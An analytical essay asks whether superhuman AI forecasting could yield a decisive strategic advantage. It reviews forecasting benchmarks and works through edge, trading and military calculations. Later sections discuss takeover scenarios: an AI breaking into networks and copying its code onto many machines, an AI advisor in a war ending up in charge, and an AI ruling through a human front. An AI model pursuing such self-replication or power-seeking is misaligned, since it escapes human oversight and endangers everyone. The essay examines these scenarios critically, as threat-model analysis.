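Brains may be one source of irreducible error. AI Impacts argues that some activity in the brain is chaotic and that errors in predicting it would grow large in less than a second. If so, even a perfect copy of a president's brain would soon stop matching the original. But election forecasters only need to know how millions of people will vote on average, and a general may only need to know which of two roads the enemy will choose. AI Impacts accepts that people are often predictable in this broader sense.

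*Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses at length a 2010 study by Sharad Goel, Daniel Reeves and colleagues, which is evidence that forecasts can improve only a little. The researchers compared *prediction markets*, in which people bet on future events, with simple statistical models. The model for American football used only which team was at home and how often each had won. The model for films used the number of cinema screens and the amount of online searching. The markets' error was about 3 per cent lower than the models' for football and 6 per cent lower for films. Reeves has since used these results to suggest that AI systems, too, will improve forecasts only a little.

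Alexander replied in 2026 that whether such gains look small depends on the comparison. Adding the teams' records to a model that knew only who was at home reduced the error by 0.8 percentage points, and switching to the market reduced it by another 0.4, half as much as the gain from learning how good the two teams were. He also thought football would understate what a good forecaster could do elsewhere, because sports leagues try to keep results uncertain through salary caps and rules that share out new players.

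Goel and Reeves had anticipated that objection. They looked separately at games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record, which made up 37 per cent of their data. The home-advantage model's typical error rose from 14.5 points to 15.1, as one would expect if it missed obvious mismatches. But the model that used the teams' records had an error of 13.5 points and the best market had 13.0, so the market still improved little on the records model.

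Alexander was not convinced, because forecasters do much better on geopolitical questions. He measures this with the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who says 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. In the football study, the markets beat a crude baseline by about 0.04. The professional forecasters on Metaculus, a website that runs forecasting tournaments, beat theirs by 0.13. This shows that geopolitical questions are more predictable, partly because some have obvious answers, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month. But we can't tell from these scores how far the professionals would beat a simple statistical model, which was the comparison Goel and Reeves made.

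### Three guesses at the limit

Alexander also estimated where the limit might be. He used a skill score based on Metaculus results. Random guessing scores −20, an average person 0, professional forecasters 35, the world's best team 40 to 50, and a perfect forecaster about 100. He then asked how high AI would score if its advance over the best humans matched some earlier advance.

One estimate is based on the step from simple models to prediction markets in the 2010 study. Another is based on the lead of Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally successful forecasters, over ordinary professionals. The last is based on chess. Alexander rounds the computers' lead up to three pawns, which he treats as about three times the difference between a world champion and an average grandmaster. To explain what the scores mean, he takes events that a market of skilled people priced at 50 per cent and that later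 happened, and estimates the average probability that the best possible AI would have given them.

| Earlier advance | Highest AI score | AI's average probability for events that happen | Typical distance from the market price | Bets needed to double capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model to market | 56 | 54% | 14 points | 17 |
| Professionals to Samotsvety | 65 | 56% | 17 points | 12 |
| Chess champions to programs | 85 | 62% | 24 points | 6 |

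The last two columns are derived from Alexander's percentages under some added assumptions. Alexander warns that he relied on rough calculations with help from AI, that Samotsvety's published record is partly an advertisement, and that his score stretches some parts of the scale more than others. The estimates also assume that the next advance will resemble an earlier one. They are best read as examples of what a limit could look like.

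### Why 54 per cent is a large edge

The AI system in Alexander's example averages 54 per cent on events the market prices at 50. A bettor who wins 54 per cent of even-money bets would need about 217 bets to double her capital with Kelly-sized stakes. The AI system would do far better than that, because some of its forecasts would be well above the market price and others well below it.

Suppose the system faces 200 questions that the market prices at 50 per cent. It says 64 per cent for half of them and 36 per cent for the other half. Suppose also that its forecasts are *calibrated*, meaning that events to which it gives a 64 per cent chance happen 64 per cent of the time. Then 64 events from one half happen and 36 from the other, 100 in all. The average probability that it gave to those 100 events is

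(64 × 64% + 36 × 36%) / 100, or about 54%.

The same result holds in general. Let f be the system's forecast, with an average of 0.5 over all the questions. A calibrated forecast of f comes true with probability f, so higher forecasts are more common among the events that happen. The average forecast for those events is

(average of f²) / 0.5 = 0.5 + 2 × (variance of f).

For this to equal 0.54, the variance must be 0.02. Its square root is 0.14, so the forecasts typically differ from the market by 14 percentage points. If the system always differs by that much and bets on its own forecasts, it wins about 64 per cent of its bets, an edge of 0.28. With Kelly-sized stakes, the logarithm of its capital then grows by about twice the variance, or 0.04, per bet, so its capital doubles in (ln 2)/0.04, or about 17 bets.

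Even a limit that seems low would therefore leave room for a large edge. If Alexander's lowest estimate is right, premise 1 holds by a wide margin, at least on questions that are hard for the market. But the calculation assumes that the bets are independent, that the stakes never move the price, and that the system is calibrated. If only half of each 14-point difference is justified, the system will stake twice as much as it should, and its capital will not grow.

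Such an edge would also be hard to see in a tournament. On these questions the market's Brier score is 0.25 and the system's is 0.23, a difference of 0.02. Chance makes the difference on a single question vary by about 0.13, so detecting the lead with reasonable confidence would take roughly 180 questions. Over 50 questions, the system would finish behind the market about 15 per cent of the time.

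### AI systems against human forecasters

A single win in the Metaculus Cup is weak evidence that an AI system forecasts better than the people it beat, because each seasonal Cup has only about 50 questions. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and an AI system from Preseen, the company that claimed large profits on Kalshi, came third. Partway through the summer Cup, Preseen's system was 40th. Two of the top ten humans from the spring were in the top ten again, along with two AI systems. Forecasters on Metaculus gave AI a 15 per cent chance of winning the summer Cup and a 95 per cent chance of winning one before 2030. An AI system then won a Cup for the first time, according to reports in September 2026.

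A ranking also depends on who else took part. Metaculus entered a bot built on an ordinary Claude model in the spring Cup, and it finished 33rd out of 1,130, in the top 3 per cent. But only 54 entrants answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and among them the bot was still 33rd, in the bottom half.

Teams of professionals have been harder to beat. Metaculus compared a professional team with a team of the best bots in four quarterly contests between mid-2024 and mid-2025. The professionals led by 11.3, 8.9, 17.7 and 20.0 points, with a margin of error of about 10 points each time, so only the 8.9-point lead could easily have been chance. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point lead means that when the professionals gave 60 per cent to what happened, the bots typically gave about 49. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) criticises the series for comparing AI with humans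 on only 48 questions. The contests also predate the latest models.

The gap has probably narrowed since then. On Metaculus's continuing leaderboard, the best general-purpose models improve by about 0.9 points a month. Developers gain roughly another nine months of progress by adding *scaffolding*, software that guides a model through its research and combines several attempts. Alexander used these figures to estimate a score of about 31 for the best AI systems in July 2026, against 36 for the top professionals, and expected AI to catch up in about six months. That would be consistent with the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to reach the human level and stop near it. Alexander gives AI about a 70 per cent chance of going far beyond the best humans, and thinks the answer should become clear within two years.

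Human forecasters may also improve by using AI tools. In an experiment with 991 people, help from GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, made forecasts 24 to 28 per cent more accurate. The best human forecaster of 2027 may therefore be harder to beat than the best of 2024.

### Matching a frozen score

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has produced the strongest claims that AI has caught up with the best human forecasters. About half its questions come from databases of figures such as share prices and temperatures, and the rest come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In October 2025 the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.081 and the best AI model's was 0.101. The models' scores were falling by 0.016 a year, which suggested the models would draw level around November 2026. In 2026 the institute announced that several models had become statistically indistinguishable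 from superforecasters.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the announcement. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its criticisms are specific. The superforecasters' score dates from July 2024, when they answered one set of questions, working mostly alone and rarely updating their forecasts. They normally work in teams and revise often, and a large earlier experiment found that teams do better than individuals. The AI models answer new questions every round, so the institute has to use statistical adjustments to compare them with the old human score, and the adjustments become less reliable over time. The institute plans to test superforecasters again in autumn 2026.

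Good Judgment also objects that some models may be copying market prices. When the prompt included those prices, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. A model that repeats the market price will score as well as the market on a leaderboard, but it has no edge over anyone who can see that price.

Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test on American interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards, in which an AI system did no worse than the market but relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters gave a 100 per cent chance of a cut, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system fell below 90 for a time. The cut happened, and someone who had bet on it at 92 per cent would have made about nine pence per pound. We can't tell from one correct forecast whether the superforecasters were right to be certain.

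*AIA Forecaster* provides better evidence that an AI system can add useful information to market forecasts. It describes a system built at the hedge fund Bridgewater, in which several AI agents research a question separately and a supervising agent looks for further evidence where they disagree. The developers found that language models' forecasts tend to be too close to 50 per cent, perhaps 60 when 85 would be right, so a final step moves them further away. On ForecastBench, the system's Brier score was 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111, a difference too small to show which is better.

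Alur and colleagues then tried the system on 1,610 questions from a busy prediction market, a set they considered much harder. The system was slightly less accurate than the market, but combining its forecasts with the market's was more accurate than using the market's alone. Forecasts that are less accurate than the market's on average can therefore still contain information that the market's lack. For example, if the market's errors are typically 10 points, the system's are typically 12, and the two sets of errors are unrelated, the best combination has typical errors of less than 8 points. In practice the errors are partly related, so the benefit is smaller.

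Both tests used questions whose answers were already known, and an online search can reveal such answers. The developers screened for these leaks and found them in 1.65 per cent of search results. They also tried 64 live questions, where leaks were impossible. The system did about as well as the market, but 64 questions are too few to show which was better. The developers warn that in markets, widely available AI forecasters may make the next round of forecasts harder for everyone.

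Nearly all these tests cover events whose outcomes are known within weeks or months, where Barak and Edelman expected AI to do well. There is much less evidence about the long-range questions on which they expected it to have little advantage. Alexander thinks some of these may be more predictable than sport. Someone who fully understood AI and economics might be able to say whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050, because the answer may depend more on facts that people don't yet understand than on chance. But he found it hard to trust AI systems on such questions. FutureSearch put the chance of a verified treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, a cause he supports, at 1 per cent, and Preseen put it at 2.2 per cent. He decided that the question was probably outside their competence.

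He also asked both systems how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. FutureSearch took five minutes, cost $8 and gave 7 per cent. Preseen gave 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 per cent, depending on how she read the question. The three forecasts are too close for any of the forecasters to have much of an edge in betting against the others, and nobody can score them until 2040.

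## Whether superhuman forecasting would give decisive power

Suppose one AI system eventually forecasts better than every human, both a week and a decade ahead. Whoever controls it could probably make money and win some contests. A decisive strategic advantage is much larger than these gains, and better forecasts would have to lead to several other things before they produced one.

### How large a lead would have to be

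Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) reserved the term "decisive strategic advantage" for advantages great enough for "complete world domination". According to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a summary of the chapter, he thought that whether a project gained such an advantage depended on its lead over its nearest rival. In past technology races, that lead was usually between a few months and a few years. Bostrom argued that even a short lead could be decisive if AI began to improve very quickly. The next table shows why, for two projects six months apart that improve at the same rate.

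| Time for capability to double | Leader's capability compared with the rival's |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |
| 1 week | 67 million times |

Forecasting accuracy can't keep growing like this, because it can't exceed perfection, and Scott Alexander's guesses all put AI's limit below that. A leader that reaches the limit can't improve any further while its rivals catch up. To keep extending its lead, it would have to use its forecasts to gain something with more room to grow, such as wealth, factories or better AI.

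In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage from an *overwhelming* one. A state with a decisive advantage would almost certainly achieve its aims against any opponent, but might lose some of its cities in the process. With an overwhelming advantage, it could achieve them with almost no harm to itself.

Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that being much more powerful than an opponent isn't enough. The United States had that advantage in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and still didn't get the political results it wanted. He also mentions North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose people use Stone Age technology and have met outsiders with violence. The island is weak evidence because other countries have little to gain from controlling it. The wars are better evidence, although superhuman forecasts might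 have helped the United States most by persuading it not to fight.

### What better forecasts could add up to

Vanessa Kosoy accepted that success depends on circumstances as well as talent, especially when other talented people are competing for the same thing. But she argued that a large enough gap in talent can still produce very lopsided results, as when an amateur plays Stockfish without a handicap. In forecasting, the gap is likely to be much smaller in any single contest. Even at Alexander's lowest estimate of AI's limit, an AI system would win about 64 per cent of even-money bets on questions that a market of skilled people prices at 50 per cent.

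Such a system could enter far more contests than a human could. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander describes AI systems that can bet on hundreds of markets every week. A system with a 64 per cent chance of winning each contest would have a 99.8 per cent chance of winning most of 101 independent contests. But contests against one opponent are unlikely to be independent, since a single mistake about that opponent could affect all of them. Even a correlation of 0.05 between the results would limit the system's chance of winning most of the contests to about 90 per cent, however many it entered.

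Alexander also expects a system that forecasts much better than humans to be better at designing policies and at noticing dangers that nobody has asked about, such as a new pandemic. He thinks these abilities would be worth more together than separately. Suppose a government avoids a disaster only if its officials notice the danger, judge it correctly and find a remedy that works. If they succeed half the time at each stage, they avoid 12.5 per cent of disasters. If better advice raises each rate to 60 per cent, they avoid 21.6 per cent, nearly three-quarters more.

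The officials would still have to take the advice. Alexander doubts they would, because he often sees intelligent people repeat false claims that they could have corrected by asking an AI system.

### Steering what nobody can predict

An AI system might not need long-range forecasts if it could keep correcting the course of events. One participant in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that a chaotic system can be easier to control than to simulate. With practice, most people can keep a broom balanced on their palm by correcting each small tilt, even though nobody can predict which way it will lean a minute later.

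Let x be how far a system has drifted from where its controller wants it, and suppose the drift doubles at every step. If she does nothing, a drift of one millimetre grows to about a kilometre in 20 steps. If she pushes back by an amount u, the next drift is

2x − u.

Suppose she can measure the drift to within a millimetre and always pushes by twice her measurement. After her first push, the drift never exceeds two millimetres, however long she continues, and she never has to look more than one step ahead.

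However, she must be able to push hard enough. If her strongest push is U, she can reduce a drift of x only if 2x − U is less than x, which means x must be less than U. An opponent who sees the same drift and can push the other way with strength D lowers that limit to U − D. If the opponent is as strong as she is, she can't guarantee control at all.

Control therefore partly supports the idea that being one step ahead is enough, but mainly for an actor who is already strong. The same participant gave the example of an election a year away. Greater intelligence doesn't help much in predicting tomorrow's polls from today's, so money and information may matter more in the campaign. A clever adviser could get both, but that would take time, and the other candidates would be trying to get them too.

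### Rivals with AI systems of their own

Barak and Edelman objected that humans facing a powerful AI system would have help from other AI systems. They imagined two firms, one run and staffed entirely by an AI system and the other led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. The first firm would have little advantage in engineering, because both use AI for that. Its advantage would have to come from long-range strategy, where Barak and Edelman expected superior intelligence to help least.

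Barak and Edelman also thought that a human chief executive could check an AI adviser's reasoning. For example, the adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss and explain that this would increase the firm's market share. An AI chief executive's best strategy might have no such explanation, and might work only if the owners followed it for years. They doubted that a sensible board would trust an unexplained strategy for that long.

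Kosoy replied that people may find it hard to get the help they need from AI tools, because even a short-range task can be difficult to specify. A company might ask an AI tool to prove that its software is secure. The proof would cover only what the company's description of the system included, so an attacker could exploit a hardware fault that the description left out.

A more serious reply is that a capable AI system would avoid long-range plans if it had no advantage in them. One commenter suggested that it would use its engineering skill to break into computer networks and copy its code onto as many machines as possible. Barak and Edelman expected AI to overtake people at hacking, among other fields. *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* argues that AI will become far better than people at most things, but not at forecasting. If so, an AI system could become very powerful even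 if its forecasts were only slightly better than a good human team's.

Barak answered that defenders would use AI tools too, so both sides would keep competing to find weaknesses first. But an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. If defenders stop 99 per cent of independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent after 100 attempts and more than 99 per cent after 500. So it matters how much damage one success can do. A bank can survive a break-in if it notices quickly and has copies of its records, but a government might not recover as easily from an intruder who stayed hidden for months.

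### Opponents who adapt and weapons that remain

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, the political scientist Weisiger (2025) doubts that even an AI system better than humans at far more than forecasting would bring easy victories. He argues that opponents in war learn to avoid predictable choices, so even a perfect intelligence would often lose. His main example is Germany's conquest of France in 1940, when German tanks attacked through the Ardennes while French and British generals were sending their forces into the Low Countries. If the generals had realised their mistake sooner, they might have surrounded the attackers. Weisiger thinks an AI system might have found the best gamble available to Germany, but the plan could still have failed.

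One reply is that randomising protects an army only against inference. A system that could intercept orders or detect troop movements might reveal where the French and British were going once they had decided. The side using it would then have less need to gamble, but would still have to fight through the Ardennes before the enemy could react.

Weisiger thinks cyberwar is where advanced AI could most plausibly outperform humans by a wide margin. But he notes that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had strong reasons to try. He adds that an AI system has no reliable way to reach a computer that is physically disconnected from outside networks. Attackers have occasionally reached such computers. The Stuxnet program, for example, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant that had no internet connection, probably after someone carried it in on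 a memory stick. Disabling every system that an enemy might use to retaliate would be much harder.

Nuclear weapons make this difference especially important. Suppose a country has 100 missile launchers and an attacker must destroy all of them to avoid retaliation. If the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of finding and destroying each launcher, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all 100 is only about 37 per cent. To raise it to 98 per cent, the attacker would need a 99.98 per cent chance against each launcher. Every additional launcher lowers the attacker's chance of complete success, whereas a hacker who needs only one success benefits from additional attempts.

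The calculation would underestimate the attacker's chances if one discovery revealed every launcher at once. Lin (2025), in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, cites several analysts who fear that AI combined with many sensors could make mobile missiles and submarines much easier to find. But he thinks it absurd to expect the states that own these weapons not to respond. They could use decoys or interfere with the sensors, and test these defences on their own forces, which they know better than the attacker does. Weisiger therefore expects nuclear weapons to keep protecting the most important interests of the states that have them.

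A state could still use advanced AI against a country without nuclear weapons, or in a dispute that nobody would risk nuclear war over. Even after a conventional victory, it would have to govern the people it had defeated. Weisiger expects AI propaganda to make governing harder, because people who suspect that an enemy's AI wrote a message may resist more strongly.

### Data, judgement and deception

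In war, a forecast can be no better than the information behind it. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, argue that good data and clear judgement about what to do become more valuable as prediction becomes easier. Georgia Tech's account of their paper names data, prediction, judgement and action as the four parts of a decision. A weather model, for example, might give a 30 per cent chance of dangerous winds, but it can't determine how many lives a general should risk to avoid a month's delay.

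Goldfarb and Lindsay expect opponents to attack an army's data and judgement instead of trying to out-predict it. Mind Matters' *Study* (2022) quotes their conclusion that AI will probably bring uncertainty and organisational friction to war rather than the "decisive shifts in military power" that some people expect.

Their argument is weaker against a system that can collect data for itself. FutureSearch's forecast about the common cold, for example, cited 212 public sources, though an enemy's war plans are usually secret. A ruler who cares only about winning also needs less judgement than a government that must weigh victory against lives, money and its allies' opinions. The need for judgement is therefore a weaker limit on such a ruler, who is also the kind people would most want to limit.

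Edward Geist goes further in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), arguing that no amount of data or computing power can reliably remove the confusion of war. Lin's review explains Geist's two reasons. First, some reports may be false, and a commander needs a theory to decide which ones to ignore, but can't get that theory from the reports because they may be unreliable. Second, each new piece of information has to fit with all the others, so the computing needed to make sense of them can grow faster than an army can add computers.

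Lin gives the best reply to the second reason. Such theorems about computing concern the worst cases, which a commander may never meet. An AI system can also look for an answer that is nearly as good as the best one, which often takes far less computing. Such an answer may be good enough for planning supply routes but not for a first strike. If the best possible plan would destroy all 100 launchers, a plan guaranteed to do at least half as well might leave as many as 50.

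Geist also expects AI to help people deceive one another. Karadeniz (2025), in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes the "fog-of-war machines" in Geist's book as systems that combine techniques such as deepfakes, false signals and radar deception. Geist thinks these machines might allow nuclear deterrence to hold, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

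A little deception could cancel a large lead in forecasting. Suppose an AI system correctly predicts which of two roads an enemy will take 64 per cent of the time. If the enemy can plant evidence that always misleads the system in a quarter of cases, and its accuracy in the rest stays the same, the system will be right only 48 per cent of the time overall, which is worse than tossing a coin.

AI deception gives the weaker forecaster a way to reduce the value of its opponent's better forecasts without improving its own, but it doesn't automatically favour the weaker side. A system that suspected deception could discount the evidence or decide by coin toss. A very good forecaster might also be very good at deceiving others, since it would know what evidence they were likely to believe.

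### Seeking power through trading

To see why these limits matter, imagine a company with $10 million and the best forecasts in the world, but no other unusual resources. It first tries to gain power by trading.

The superhuman forecaster begins with prediction markets, which are too small for it to use most of its $10 million. If it places 300 bets of $2,000 a week, like the system in the earlier example, but with an edge of 0.28, it makes about $8.7 million a year and never has more than $600,000 at stake in a week.

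The company then moves to the stock market, where it can place much larger bets. Suppose it correctly predicts a rise of 0.4 per cent in each of 500 shares every trading day. If these shares are like the one in the earlier market impact example, each forecast is worth about $7,500, and the company makes roughly $940 million a year before the cost of selling. Capacity still limits its profit. To make 100 times as much from the same shares, it would have to predict rises of nearly 1.9 per cent, almost as large as the shares' usual daily movement of 2 per cent.

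A forecasting edge would also be hard to keep secret while using it to gain power. One commenter on KatjaGrace's post imagined a hedge fund secretly using AI to seek world domination, and expected other traders to notice its success quickly and regulators to investigate. The Medallion fund hid its methods for decades, but it limited its size, and a company that wants power can't stay small. After seven months, Preseen already had rivals with similar systems.

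Even if the company keeps its secret, it will still need a way to turn money into power. The United States spends roughly a thousand times $940 million on its armed forces every year. In the same post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become something like 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated than to take everyone else's.

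A commenter replied that the company wouldn't need to control most of the world economy if it could control the most important armies, and that it could hide how much it owned by splitting into many apparently unrelated businesses. Christiano responded to the first point that even a 1,000-fold increase would leave the team smaller than the world's armed forces. Hiding its ownership might delay confiscation, but it would make the company's power harder to use, since the company could hardly give orders to a government without revealing itself.

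### Seeking power through military advice

The company could instead offer its forecasts to the armed forces of a medium-sized country. It would first have to persuade the generals that the forecasts are good. With the lead that Alexander's lowest estimate implies, it would need about 180 difficult questions to show that it was better than a market. The country's intelligence service could probably supply these within a few months by asking about elections, missile tests and troop movements. But a good record on such questions would be much weaker evidence that the system could predict the result of an invasion, because invasions are rare.

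Once the generals trust the company, the need for secrecy limits how much its system can help them. They must give the system their own secret reports, and an enemy who learns of this will have a strong reason to plant false evidence in them. The system will be most useful if the enemy doesn't know it exists, but the generals may reveal it by acting on every forecast.

Suppose the secret holds and the system's advice raises the army's chance of winning each battle from 50 to 60 per cent. The number of battles again limits how much this edge helps. In a war of five independent battles, the army would win most of them 68 per cent of the time. Raising that figure to 98 per cent would take about 100 battles, and few armies could survive that many.

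An army with better forecasts may still run out of equipment. Weisiger points out that modern weapons destroy equipment so quickly that an army using advanced AI would depend on constant replacements. Suppose the army starts with 10,000 drones, loses 1,000 a day and receives 200 new ones a day. It will run out in less than two weeks. If better forecasts halve its losses, it can keep going for about a month. But if its factories can produce 500 drones a day, the same forecasts let it fight indefinitely, while without them it would run out in 20 days. A lead in forecasting can be decisive here, but only for a country whose factories can already come close to replacing its losses.

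If the enemy has nuclear weapons, the army is unlikely to get much further, because even excellent advice can't make a first strike safe. If the enemy has none and the army wins, the power belongs to the army and its government, which could cancel the company's contract or seize its computers. According to KatjaGrace's summary, large powers may want to take control of AI projects if they expect an explosion in AI capability. A company that has just helped win a war would be an obvious target for such a takeover.

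Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, suggested in a comment that an AI system could begin as a "strategic advisor" to one side in a war and end up in charge. He compared this to Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, who each conquered an American empire with a few hundred Spaniards by recruiting local people who had their own reasons to fight its rulers. Other commenters objected that disease had killed many of the Spaniards' enemies and that local allies had made the Spanish armies much larger.

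As Cortés and Pizarro showed, a small group can gain power through larger allies who expect to keep it for themselves. Kosoy thought an AI system could also act through a human who appeared to be in charge, and that many people would volunteer in return for promises of wealth and status. But Cortés and Pizarro had their own soldiers. An adviser without soldiers would have to make itself so useful that its clients would lose too much by removing it, and then persuade them to give up powers they had intended to keep.

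### How long a lead stays exclusive

Both routes depend on rivals not having equally good forecasts, and current leads in AI forecasting seem short. Alexander's figures from July 2026 suggest that specialist developers are only about nine months ahead of ordinary AI models. If so, a rival could match today's best specialist system by waiting nine months and using an ordinary model. Several people in the field told Alexander that this estimate was too low, but specialist companies also compete with one another, and the gaps between them may be much smaller.

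In the trading example, nine months of exclusive forecasts would earn about $700 million, and five years would earn about $4.7 billion. Capacity limits the company's profits in both cases, so neither sum is enough to dominate the world. The length of exclusivity matters more in war. An army with a nine-month lead may have time for only a few major battles, while one with a five-year lead can wait for favourable opportunities and build the weapons it needs. A short lead may also tempt a government to attack before its advantage disappears.

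Once the enemy has equally good forecasts, the army no longer has an edge from prediction, but it does not automatically lose what it has already gained. If it used its nine months to capture a port or destroy a fleet, the enemy cannot reverse that with good forecasts alone.

A rival might catch up faster by stealing the AI model, though Delaney notes that it could still fall behind if it had too few computers to use the model fully. That shortage may not limit forecasting much. At $8 each, the price of the forecast about colds, 10,000 forecasts a day would cost a government about $29 million a year. AI research might require far more computing, so a country could match its rival's forecasts and still fall behind in developing the next system.

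The developer of a general AI model could have a longer exclusive lead if it kept its best model for itself. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander reports that a reviewer suggested AI companies already use advice from unreleased models to make strategic decisions. He describes the reviewer as having "minimal inside information", so this is little more than a rumour. But outsiders would struggle to rule it out, since they can't measure the lead of a model they haven't seen.

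A rival who can't copy a system might attack it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that countries would sabotage a rival's data centres to stop it from being the only one with *superintelligence*, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field. Delaney puts the chance that China would expect such a system to leave it almost powerless at about 70 per cent. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would delay American development by at least six months through sabotage or other attacks, and if it did so, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Together these give about a 25 per cent chance that the threat of attack would slow AI development in this way. A system that was superhuman only at forecasting would probably alarm other governments less, so its owner might keep the lead for longer but could gain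 less power from it.
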